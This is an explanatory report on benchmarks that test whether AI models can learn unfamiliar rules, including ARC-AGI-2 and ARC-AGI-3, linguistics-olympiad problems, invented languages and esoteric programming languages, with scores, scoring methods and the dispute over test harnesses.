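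Most of these scores are on the public evaluation puzzles, which teams have generally found easier than the private ones. The scores are still evidence that a system can learn an abstract rule without first training on most of the internet. On ARC-AGI-2, though, CompressARC, the Tiny Recursive Model and Vakde's network all scored 8% or less.

AlexNot uses no neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe it as a search for the program that best compresses a puzzle. It starts with a population of candidate programs, keeps and varies the better ones, and uses hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge to guide the search. It resembles the 2020 method, except that it favors short programs and doesn't try every combination. It learns a program that people can read.

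AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 (13.33%), with about 30 seconds of computing on each. Its makers estimate that this costs $0.000035 per puzzle, over 5,000 times less than the leading contest entries of 2025. Case and Danger compare its score with those entries' results on the private set, but this favors AlexNot because anyone can look at the public puzzles while writing pattern detectors.

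They also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which they present as evidence that the two approaches work better together. The evidence is weak, because Nguyen and Trinh averaged 28.96% with NVARC's released model alone and found that identical runs typically differ by about two points. The difference of 2.57 points could easily be luck.

### The scores at the end of 2026

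Large commercial models went from 3% on ARC-AGI-2 to nearly perfect scores in 18 months. In December 2025, the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. All three scored well above the human volunteers' success rate, but not above what the volunteers achieved as a group.

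Ten models have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%. They may all be failing the same one or two puzzles, which would suggest something odd about those puzzles, such as an ambiguous rule.

These models work out a puzzle's rule in their reasoning text, as o3 did. It is less clear how much of their skill comes from training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize saw one sign of such training in 2025, when Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's code numbers for colours without being told what they meant.

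The offline contest is stricter in one respect, because it fixes the amount of computing. Each entry has twelve hours on four graphics processors to solve all 240 semi-private and private puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle, which is slightly more than people usually take. The best private score under these limits was 24.03% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the contest's Grand Prize, in the results released on December 4, 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second.

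Faisal put Chen's winnings at roughly $450,000, including awards for papers. That is consistent with the $425,000 first prize listed on the official contest page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. The bonus figures don't match. The page listed $200,000 for the first eligible entry to reach 85%, but Faisal wrote that the four successful teams shared $150,000.

Faisal credited the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test, but did not explain how Chen's system works. Two other entries show more clearly what worked within the contest's limits. Both used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a reasoning model that anyone can download. To fit it into the available memory, both had to remove some of its *experts*, the specialised parts that it switches between as it works.

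Nguyen and Trinh got 56.67% from this model by letting it test its programs. They had worked out the effect of the time limit with a smaller model in the same series, which can write about 62,000 tokens for each test input within the twelve-hour limit. That is enough for one long attempt at every input but not two, so they gave every input a long first attempt before starting any second one. The model also wrote a Python program after each answer, and if the program reproduced the solved pairs, its output could serve as the second attempt. These changes, a limit on how long the model could think, and some further training raised the smaller model's score from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of the improvement came from organising the work better, not from the training.

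Frieder's entry, which scored 87.22%, used the larger model on the same hardware. Several copies of the model worked on a puzzle separately, each writing and testing its own programs. A further stage inspected their solutions and revised the proposed answers. One of Frieder's final entries also loaded weights from additional reinforcement learning before it began. The system therefore expressed a puzzle's rule in programs, but finding the rule also depended on reasoning text and on what the model had learned in training.

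Both scores are for the semi-private puzzles, so they can be compared with each other but not exactly with Chen's. The two systems were built on the same model, so the 30-point gap between them shows how much depends on the surrounding software and the final stages of training. The model mattered too, since NVARC's older and much smaller one never scored above 35% in Nguyen and Trinh's experiments, whatever they trained it on and however they scheduled its work. Entrants in 2026 had the same twelve hours as those in 2025, but they could start with a model whose developer had already paid to train it to reason.

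## What changes when the rules must be discovered by acting?

The designer of a grid puzzle chooses the examples, and the solver knows that the answer is a grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games with no examples, instructions or stated task. The player has to find out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win, and can learn this only by trying things. Bruner's participants also chose their own evidence, one card at a time, but they knew they were looking for a rule, and the experimenter told them after each card whether it fitted.

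Each game takes place on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. *ARC-AGI-3* lists seven possible actions: five keys, an undo, and selecting a single cell. Selecting a cell accounts for most of the possible moves, because there are 4,096 cells. Nothing changes between turns, so a player can think for as long as it likes.

The first level of a game is an easy introduction. Later levels add rules and require the player to combine them with earlier ones. The designers avoided numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and they checked that the games differed enough from one another. They also had programs play at random for up to a million steps to make sure that luck alone would not win any level after the first. Random play can win a first level, and in the game ls20 it does so once in 355 attempts.

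Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and the last 55 are private and used for the annual contest. The public games are deliberately easier than the hidden ones and include only some of the kinds of rules found in the hidden ones.

### Two of the public games

The first level of the game ka59 contains two characters and two target outlines. A new player might press a key and see one character move. That shows what the key does, but not that the outlines are destinations or that the player can switch to the other character. In the second level, shapes matter, and the player also has to push things into place.

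A model can win the first level without understanding it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 37 actions while wrongly inferring that a click teleported the character it controlled. On the second level it concluded that it should fill each target by clicking it, and never recovered.

Many people got stuck at the same point. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, of the ten people who tried the game ka59, three completed no levels, two completed only the first, and three finished all seven.

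The game ar25 is about reflections. In its first level, movements are mirrored, and in the second, the player can also move the mirror line. If the line is at column c, an object at column x has its reflection at 2c − x. Moving the object one column right therefore moves the reflection one column left, but moving the line one column right moves the reflection two columns right. A player who knows the equation needs only to let c vary in the second level, which will confuse anyone who has noticed only that the reflection moves the opposite way.

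### Scoring by actions

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each completed level, it is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the system took, and h is a human baseline for that level. Because of the square, a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both set the maximum at 1.15. A system reaches that maximum with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer earns no further credit.

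A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. An incomplete level scores zero. The game score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

The table works through an invented run on a game with six levels, the last of which the system fails to complete.

| Level (weight) | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
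|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 9.3 and the weights to 21, so the system scores 44.3%. It could not have scored more than 15/21, or 71.4%, no matter how efficient it had been on the first five levels.

Opus 4.7 scored 2.04% on ka59, all of it from the first level. The weights of the seven levels add up to 28, so the score implies a baseline of about 28 actions, since (28/37)²/28 is 2.04%. The same model scored only 0.15% on ar25, where it had understood the first level but apparently took over four times as many actions as the baseline. It therefore scored about 14 times as high on ka59, where its theory was wrong, as on ar25, where its theory was right. A score from a single easy level is weak evidence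 of understanding. Later levels are a better test because a wrong theory is less likely to keep working, and they carry more weight.

To limit costs, the organisers stop a system that has used five times the human baseline on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. This is true of the level itself, but a system stopped on level 2 also can't play the later levels, where it might have done better after a slow start.

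### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them on terms similar to those for the ARC-AGI-2 volunteers. There, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

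The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, and by the last level only the more successful players remain. In bp35, only two of 14 people finished, so the baseline for the final level is the higher of their two counts.

ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline. Soon after launch it switched to the median, because it had found a level where an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution however well someone played afterwards. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level scored less than 100% overall, even if they easily beat it on every other level. Together the changes raised scores by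 about half a percentage point. ARC Prize also issued new versions of 15 of the 25 public games, according to its release notes.

With the new limit, a system no longer has to match the baseline on every level to get a perfect score. In a six-level game, it could take five times as many actions as the baseline on the first level, earn the maximum on the other five, and still get 100%.

As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize bases its claim that the games are 100% solvable on a group's results, not a typical person's. Its published results for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on those games. Both figures may be slightly high, because the organisers counted only sessions of more than 30 actions as attempts and excluded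 people who rushed through the games with little effort.

The contrast between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1% is misleading because it compares a group of people with a single AI system. A fairer figure for people would have been around 50%, still about a hundred times the best AI score in March. A forum user, momom2, called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers had chosen their measure to get the result. That is too harsh, because they published their selection rules, and those rules are adequate for showing that untrained people can solve every game. Another of momom2's complaints, that the score doesn't show performance above the human level, mattered little in March but matters now.

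### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the organisers tested four leading models, and the best scored 0.5%. The table shows how official scores on the semi-private games rose during 2026. A *harness* is the software around a model that controls its input, memory and tools during a test.

| Month | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
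| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness using OpenAI's own settings | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, harness using OpenAI's own settings | 100% |

The test conditions also changed slightly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported that running Opus 4.8 on the 55 semi-private games had cost more than $10,000, so the organisers decided to limit spending on each game. They also rewrote the standard prompt to invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. The original prompt stated only that a model's whole reply would carry over.

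Opus 5 scored 30.2% but might have scored higher at its maximum reasoning setting. ARC Prize only had time to test it at the "high" setting (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten before.

OpenAI is no longer the only company with a score near 100%. In November, ARC Prize listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. Its score for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which matches the result with OpenAI's settings rather than the standard 62.7%, so the other high scores may also come from companies' own settings. Faisal confirms that GPT-6.2 reached 100% with OpenAI's settings. The list has no standard score for GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon or Fable 5.2, so Astra's 62.7% in September is still the clearest guide to what a leading model can do under standard conditions.

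Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are far behind on the games. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in its October version, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. Skill at grid puzzles doesn't explain the difference. On ARC-AGI-2, the DeepSeek model got 78.1% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small got 81.7%, not much less than Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%. But Sonnet scored 72.44% on the games, and Inkling scored 2.55%. The gap is probably partly because the interactive test requires something that the grid puzzles don't, and partly because the harness suits some models much better than others.

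### What went wrong in 160 replays

In May, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but failed to use that information to form a plan. In cd82, a player has to turn a container the right way and dip it in paint to recreate a pattern in the top left corner. Opus 4.7 had identified a key that rotated the container by its fourth action and another that poured or dipped the paint by its sixth. It never combined the two actions into a plan, and it scored zero. Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 finished it.

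The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban, even though the designers had left out cultural symbols. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout and wasted actions testing Breakout's rules. This looks like the interference from old associations that Tetewsky and Sternberg had suspected in people.

The third problem was winning a level without learning how the game worked, as Opus 4.7 did in ka59. The two models tended to fail differently. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to commit to it. In ar25, it named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

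The evidence about GPT-5.5 is weaker than that about Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize prompted it to describe its thinking in a separate run. OpenAI later found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. A model that has to interpret the game afresh each turn might well keep returning to the idea of Tetris. Forgetting is a weaker explanation for why Opus 4.7 held on to a false theory about clicking.

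### Compact notes and fewer actions

The stronger models wrote down the rules of a game more precisely. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. GPT-6 Astra went further and made up a shorthand for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, one of its plans listed the changes in order as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" (8 and 10 are colours). Other notes recorded which cell to click for each operation, or the player's position and direction and what it was carrying.

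Notes like these address the main failure seen in the spring. They go beyond observations such as "This key rotates the container" by listing positions, rules and operations that a player can use to plan. The notation was also short, which helps when a model keeps only its visible notes between turns.

With OpenAI's settings and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its score would have been almost the same if it had used only 7% fewer, which supports momom2's complaint. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve games but still need much more exploration than people. That remains true of brute-force methods, but leading models mostly either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

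A system could score 62.7% by taking 26% more actions than the baseline on every level, or by playing 63% of the games perfectly and scoring zero on the rest. ARC Prize's observation suggests that Astra's standard score is closer to the second case.

Astra was less economical when measured by cost. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game finished. If people finish 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game costs about $35, or a tenth of Astra's cost. ARC Prize pointed out that most of a tester's fee pays for time and willingness rather than thinking. At ordinary electricity prices, the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

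ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what it saw. The human testers had no such tools, so the organisers treat these results as the combined performance of a model and its software.

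### The dispute over the harness

At launch, ARC Prize planned to use no harness for official scores beyond a short common prompt. It reasoned that a future general intelligence wouldn't need help designed for a particular task, just as a person can walk into the testing centre and start playing. An early experiment supported this policy. With a harness from a team at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but it stayed at 0% on bp35. The gain on tr87 shows that the model could read the grids, which it receives as text. The failure on bp35 suggests that the harness's strategies suited only some games.

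OpenAI objected in July that the common test conditions were not neutral. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, although the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI had trained its models to keep their reasoning and to summarise a long conversation before continuing, a step it calls *compaction*.

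OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games again with these two settings on. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains any information about the games. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the change arguably made the comparison with human testers fairer.

François Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he accepts general settings if their developer didn't make them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to every customer, but he doesn't accept software built for the benchmark. Companies might then use different settings, which he considered tolerable as long as they reported the settings and the cost.

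Schema, the harness described by Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, shows how much specialised software can improve a model's performance. The model decides what the objects in a game are, writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program. This is similar to the refinement loops that worked on grid puzzles, except that the model must choose the actions that produce its examples.

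With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games where, with the same weights, it had scored 13.3% and 38.3%. A combination of two Anthropic models reached 98.98%. Part of the improvement came because Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. The public games are also easier, and harness designers can study them. The experiment still shows that models from July could do most of what these games require if something made them write down and test their theories.

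In September, ARC Prize began to report two scores, each from a different harness. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal conditions and lets the model decide what to write down. The second, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that a company designed for its own model. The table shows Astra's results with both harnesses at each level of reasoning effort, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

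| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

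In the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with the low reasoning setting. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on the low setting reasons in private and loses the result. If so, the lower scores in the standard harness partly measure how well a model records its reasoning, which is a different ability from working out the rules of a game.

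The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly criticized comparisons of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. But the headline goes too far, since Astra did much better than its predecessor in either harness. Under the standard conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With private reasoning and compaction turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones.

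### The offline contest

The annual contest lets teams build systems specifically for these games, which the official leaderboard tries to exclude. In a preview in summer 2025, with three hidden games, Tufa Labs won with a score of 12.58%. Its system, StochasticGoose, used a small image network to predict which actions would change anything on the screen, and learned by trial and error as it played. Its exploration was better informed than random play, but according to *ARC-AGI-3*, it still relied on chance to find a winning combination.

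Faisal reported that Tufa Labs also won the full contest in 2026, with a score of 72.56%. A competitor called Fields Model came second. The winning systems run offline and are open source. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets* also covers a highly ranked agent for these games.

The contest uses the private games and the leaderboard uses the semi-private ones, so the scores aren't exactly comparable. But the choice of games is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 72.56% and DeepSeek's 5.81%. The gap suggests that software and training aimed at this kind of game can provide much of what open-weight models lack on the leaderboard. An employer automating one kind of task might be happy with such preparation, but ARC Prize counts it as overfitting because the score reflects the designers' intelligence as well as the system's.

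### Exploring first and answering questions later

ARC-AGI-3 tests understanding only through winning, but a player can win with a false idea of the rules, as Opus 4.7 did on the first level of ka59. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (2025), by Archana Warrier and colleagues, introduced AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds that a test-taker explores without any goal or reward before finding out what it has to do.

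Each world has three kinds of task, for a total of 129 tasks. In the first, the test-taker sees a sequence of events with part of it hidden and has to work out what the hidden part looked like. The second is a planning task, in which the test-taker has to bring the world into a given state. In the third, the world follows the familiar rules at first, then one of them changes, and the test-taker has to notice when.

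A player who believed that clicking teleports a character could get through the first level of ka59, but would probably fail a test like AutumnBench if it required predicting what happens after a click. Detecting changes by luck is even harder, because the player needs to know what should have happened. AutumnBench's three tasks also test manipulation more directly than a game does, since the test-taker doesn't know while exploring how it will have to use its knowledge.

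AutumnBench doesn't count exploration against the score, so it measures what a learner ends up knowing but not how little experience it needed. A system that tried every action in every position could do well on AutumnBench but would score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3.

Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better than all three, and more computing helped the models in only some of the worlds. People often reset a world or did nothing for a turn to see what would happen, while the models mostly kept clicking and pressing keys. When later evidence contradicted what a model had learned, the model often failed to revise it, much as Opus 4.7 did in ka59. All three models are several generations older than Astra, so these results don't show whether a system that plays ARC-AGI-3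 almost perfectly would also detect a rule change.

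## What other invented structures serve as tests?

ARC's puzzles and games all use grids of coloured cells, so a system trained heavily on such grids might do well on both without being good at learning anything else. Other researchers have built tests from unfamiliar human languages, written rules, strange programming languages and shuffled alphabets. All of these can be given as text, the format language models handle best.

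### A puzzle in Somali

At a linguistics olympiad, school students get words or sentences from a language they have never studied, with translations, and have to work out its rules. One British puzzle, by Harold Somers, is about Somali verbs. The table shows a small puzzle that uses the same rules. The last column respells every word by swapping letters.

| Meaning | Somali | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
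| I brought | keenay | niisel |
| she brought | keentay | niistel |
| I waited | sugay | bajel |
| she waited | sugtay | bajtel |
| I left | baxay | feqel |
| she left | baxday | feqdel |
| I found | helay | kirel |
| she found | heshay | kishel |
| I sewed | tolay | turel |
| she sewed | ? | ? |
| she did | fashay | geshel |
| I did | ? | ? |

The first four Somali words suggest that *-ay* means "I" and *-tay* means "she". By that rule, "she left" should be *baxtay*, but it is *baxday*, so *t* must turn into *d* after *x*. "She found" should be *heltay* but is *heshay*, so *l* and *t* must merge into *sh*. "She sewed" is therefore *toshay*.

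The last question requires working backwards from *fashay* to the verb. If the *sh* comes from *l* and *t*, the verb is *fal* and "I did" is *falay*. But the examples allow the verb to be *fash*, with the *t* disappearing after *sh*, in which case "I did" would also be *fashay*. As with ★, the expected answer depends on the solver preferring a rule it already needs.

A Somali speaker could fill in the middle column from memory but would have to work out the last one, where the answers are *tushel* and *gerel*. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) disguises 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad in this way, with up to six versions of each.

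Letter swaps have to preserve the sound patterns a solver might use. In Somali, *t* becomes *d* after *q*, *c* and *x*, which stand for sounds made far back in the mouth or throat. A solver may notice what these three letters have in common, so Khouja and colleagues swapped them only with one another. They did not change *t*, *d*, *dh* and *sh*. In a Turkish problem, the suffix meaning "-less" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*, so each pair of vowels had to stay together.

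### How much the disguise matters

The best models scored about 59% on the original problems. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, scored highest on the disguised ones, with 48% overall, 81% on the easiest level and 31% on the hardest. When Khouja and colleagues counted only its worst result across the versions of each question, its score fell to 29%, so it often solved a problem in one spelling and failed it in another.

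Part of the drop from 59% to 48% may have nothing to do with recall. Khouja and colleagues also gave six easy problems to 172 university graduates who spoke only English. Those given the original spelling scored 21.7%, and those given a disguised version scored 16%. Few of them could have known the languages, which included Warlpiri and Kabyle, so the odd spelling probably made the problems harder or more discouraging. On the same six problems, reasoning models lost about as much as people did.

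Other results are clearer evidence of recall. The disguise lowered models' scores most on widely spoken languages, by almost 60 points on the Japanese, Finnish and Italian problems. GPT-4o also solved some undisguised problems after the researchers removed the information needed to work them out. For example, it could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh because it had already learned Welsh.

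The human scores are surprisingly low, given that the six problems were meant for children aged 10 to 14. Only half of the adults beat random guessing. But the adults worked online for modest pay and had no training in such puzzles, so their scores are a poor guide to what a motivated person can do.

The International Linguistics Olympiad provides a much stronger comparison. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems from the 2026 contest, which nobody outside the olympiad had seen. The problems covered colour words in Yélî Dnye, family terms in Sakurabiat, the sounds and spelling of Central Alaskan Yup'ik, and the grammar of Iquito and Komnzo. Official jury members marked the answers without knowing which model had produced them. They used the same marking schemes as for the students, which gave separate points for explaining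 the rules.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored high enough for a gold medal. According to the International Linguistics Olympiad's *Bucharest 2026* (2026), only 14 of the 255 human contestants won gold. Most contestants came through national competitions, and many prepare by solving old problems, so Opus 4.8 matched some of the best-trained young solvers in the world. Sánchez and colleagues also found that models' knowledge of some of the languages didn't help them significantly.

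The change was rapid. After the 2025 olympiad, yongzx reported in *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?* that GPT-5 Pro had answered only 8 of 98 questions correctly without internet access. It did very well with access, partly because it could find the official solutions. This was one person's informal test with no jury, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them is very large.

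Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in June 2026. The standard harness may have lowered its score, as it did for OpenAI's models. Even so, Opus 4.8 evidently could not yet work out a simple game by playing it, although it could infer the grammar of an unknown language from a page of examples.

Smaller systems did badly at the olympiad problems. Sánchez and colleagues ran an open contest that gave each entry 30 minutes on one modest graphics processor and drew 731 submissions from 46 teams. The jury marked two of the systems, and both scored among the bottom 5% of students. Automatic scoring gave partial credit for similar spelling. It ranked the marked systems in the same order as the jury but gave the weak ones about 13 points too many. A wrong answer to these puzzles often contains most of the right letters, because the solver can copy them from the question.

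### Learning a language from a book

An olympiad problem fits on a page or two. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2024), by Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, gives models something closer to a whole language. It uses Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers, in Indonesia, and hardly appears online. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the system gets a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and 375 sentences with translations, and has to translate new sentences into or out of English.

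The scores, which are now out of date, run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short strings of letters a translation shares with the correct one. The best model of the time scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. One person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.

These results seemed to show that a model could learn grammar by reading about it. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this by separating the book's translated examples from its explanations and giving each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows the scores on a similar scale that also takes whole words into account.

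| Material supplied | Into English | Into Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples only | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| Explanations only | 27.5 | 22.6 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for nearly all of its benefit to translation. Gemini translated into Kalamang somewhat better with the whole book than with the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues could explain the difference by how many of the test sentences' words each text contained. The explanations probably helped for the same reason, since they mention Kalamang words in passing. A small translation program trained only on the examples scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

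Gemini could make some use of grammatical information in other tasks. When it had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from one with its words rearranged, adding a long description of the language's main features to the book's examples improved its accuracy by up to three points. The translation test was therefore part of the problem, because it gives a lot of credit for finding the right words even if the grammar is wrong. Aycock and colleagues also criticised the human comparison, because the person might have learned from the test sentences while taking the test.

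Another weakness of Kalamang as a test of new models is that its grammar is freely available online, so developers may since have used it as training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* by inventing a language, Camlang, and keeping its grammar and 1,511-entry dictionary private.

Every feature of Camlang exists in some human language, but no known language combines them all. Its vowels have to match within a word, as in Turkish, and its consonants change where some parts of a word meet, somewhat as in Welsh. For example, *lichéwcymyśür* means "when you are answering". It has seven parts, and joining their dictionary forms would give *lixcéwcemasjur*, which isn't a word. A reader has to undo the sound changes before looking up the parts.

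The test consists of 47 everyday questions, such as how a cat could get to another continent. Each has six possible answers, so random guessing would get 17% right. GPT-5 got 96% right in English and 47% in Camlang. A first-year linguistics student at Oxford got 91% and 87%, taking about 11 minutes per Camlang question. Liu and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that most of their correct answers came from recognising a few words, although GPT-5 showed some grasp of the grammar.

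OpenAI's o3 did worse when it could search the grammar and dictionary as files (28%) than when it received their full text (47%). This may be because it searched for words as they appeared in the question, and the dictionary lists few of those forms. The comparison with people relies on one linguistics student, so it shows that a person can learn Camlang but not how well most people would. GPT-5 was more than a year old by December 2026, and the olympiad results suggest that newer models would do much better.

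### Rules and information supplied in writing

Language makes a demanding test because many rules apply at once. *KOR-Bench* (2024) uses much smaller structures, with 125 hand-made rules in five categories and ten problems for each rule. One category contains made-up arithmetic operations much like ★, but the test gives the definition and the solver only has to apply it. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 73% of the problems correctly and GPT-4o answered 58%.

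*CL-bench* (2026) requires more reading. Experts wrote long documents containing information that they invented or that is very hard to find elsewhere, then wrote tasks that depend on it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), a later study of the benchmark, reports 1,899 tasks in four groups: reasoning about a field of knowledge, applying a system of rules, carrying out a procedure, and discovering patterns in data or simulating a system. The documents average 10,400 tokens, and the longest has about 65,000.

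GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved 23.7% of the benchmark with the documents, but only 0.9% when they were removed from 1,000 tasks. This unusually direct check against recall shows that nearly all of the model's success depended on what it had just read.

GPT-5.1 could have understood most of what it read and still received its low score. The benchmark has 31,592 marking criteria, or almost 17 per task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them on only about a quarter of the tasks.

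The hard part of *CL-bench* also seems to be keeping track of many stated requirements at once, rather than working out hidden rules. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* traced 95.5% of about 17,500 requirements to the task or the document. Most were stated there explicitly, and only 2% had to be inferred from an implicit example. Twelve existing methods of helping models use long texts improved little on giving them the whole document.

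### Programming in strange languages

A programming language is a set of written rules that a computer can check exactly. *EsoLang-Bench* uses five that were designed to be odd. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid of symbols that the computer can read in any direction. In Whitespace, the computer ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. A program in Shakespeare looks like the script of a play.

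Models got the language's documentation and a problem, and had to write a program that passed all six tests. The problems ranged from adding two numbers to well-known algorithms. The best score in any of these languages was GPT-5.4's 11.2% in Befunge-98, or nine problems out of 80. GPT-5.4 had up to five attempts at each problem and saw what its program had done wrong after each failure. With a single attempt and no examples, it solved two problems. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average across the models and languages.

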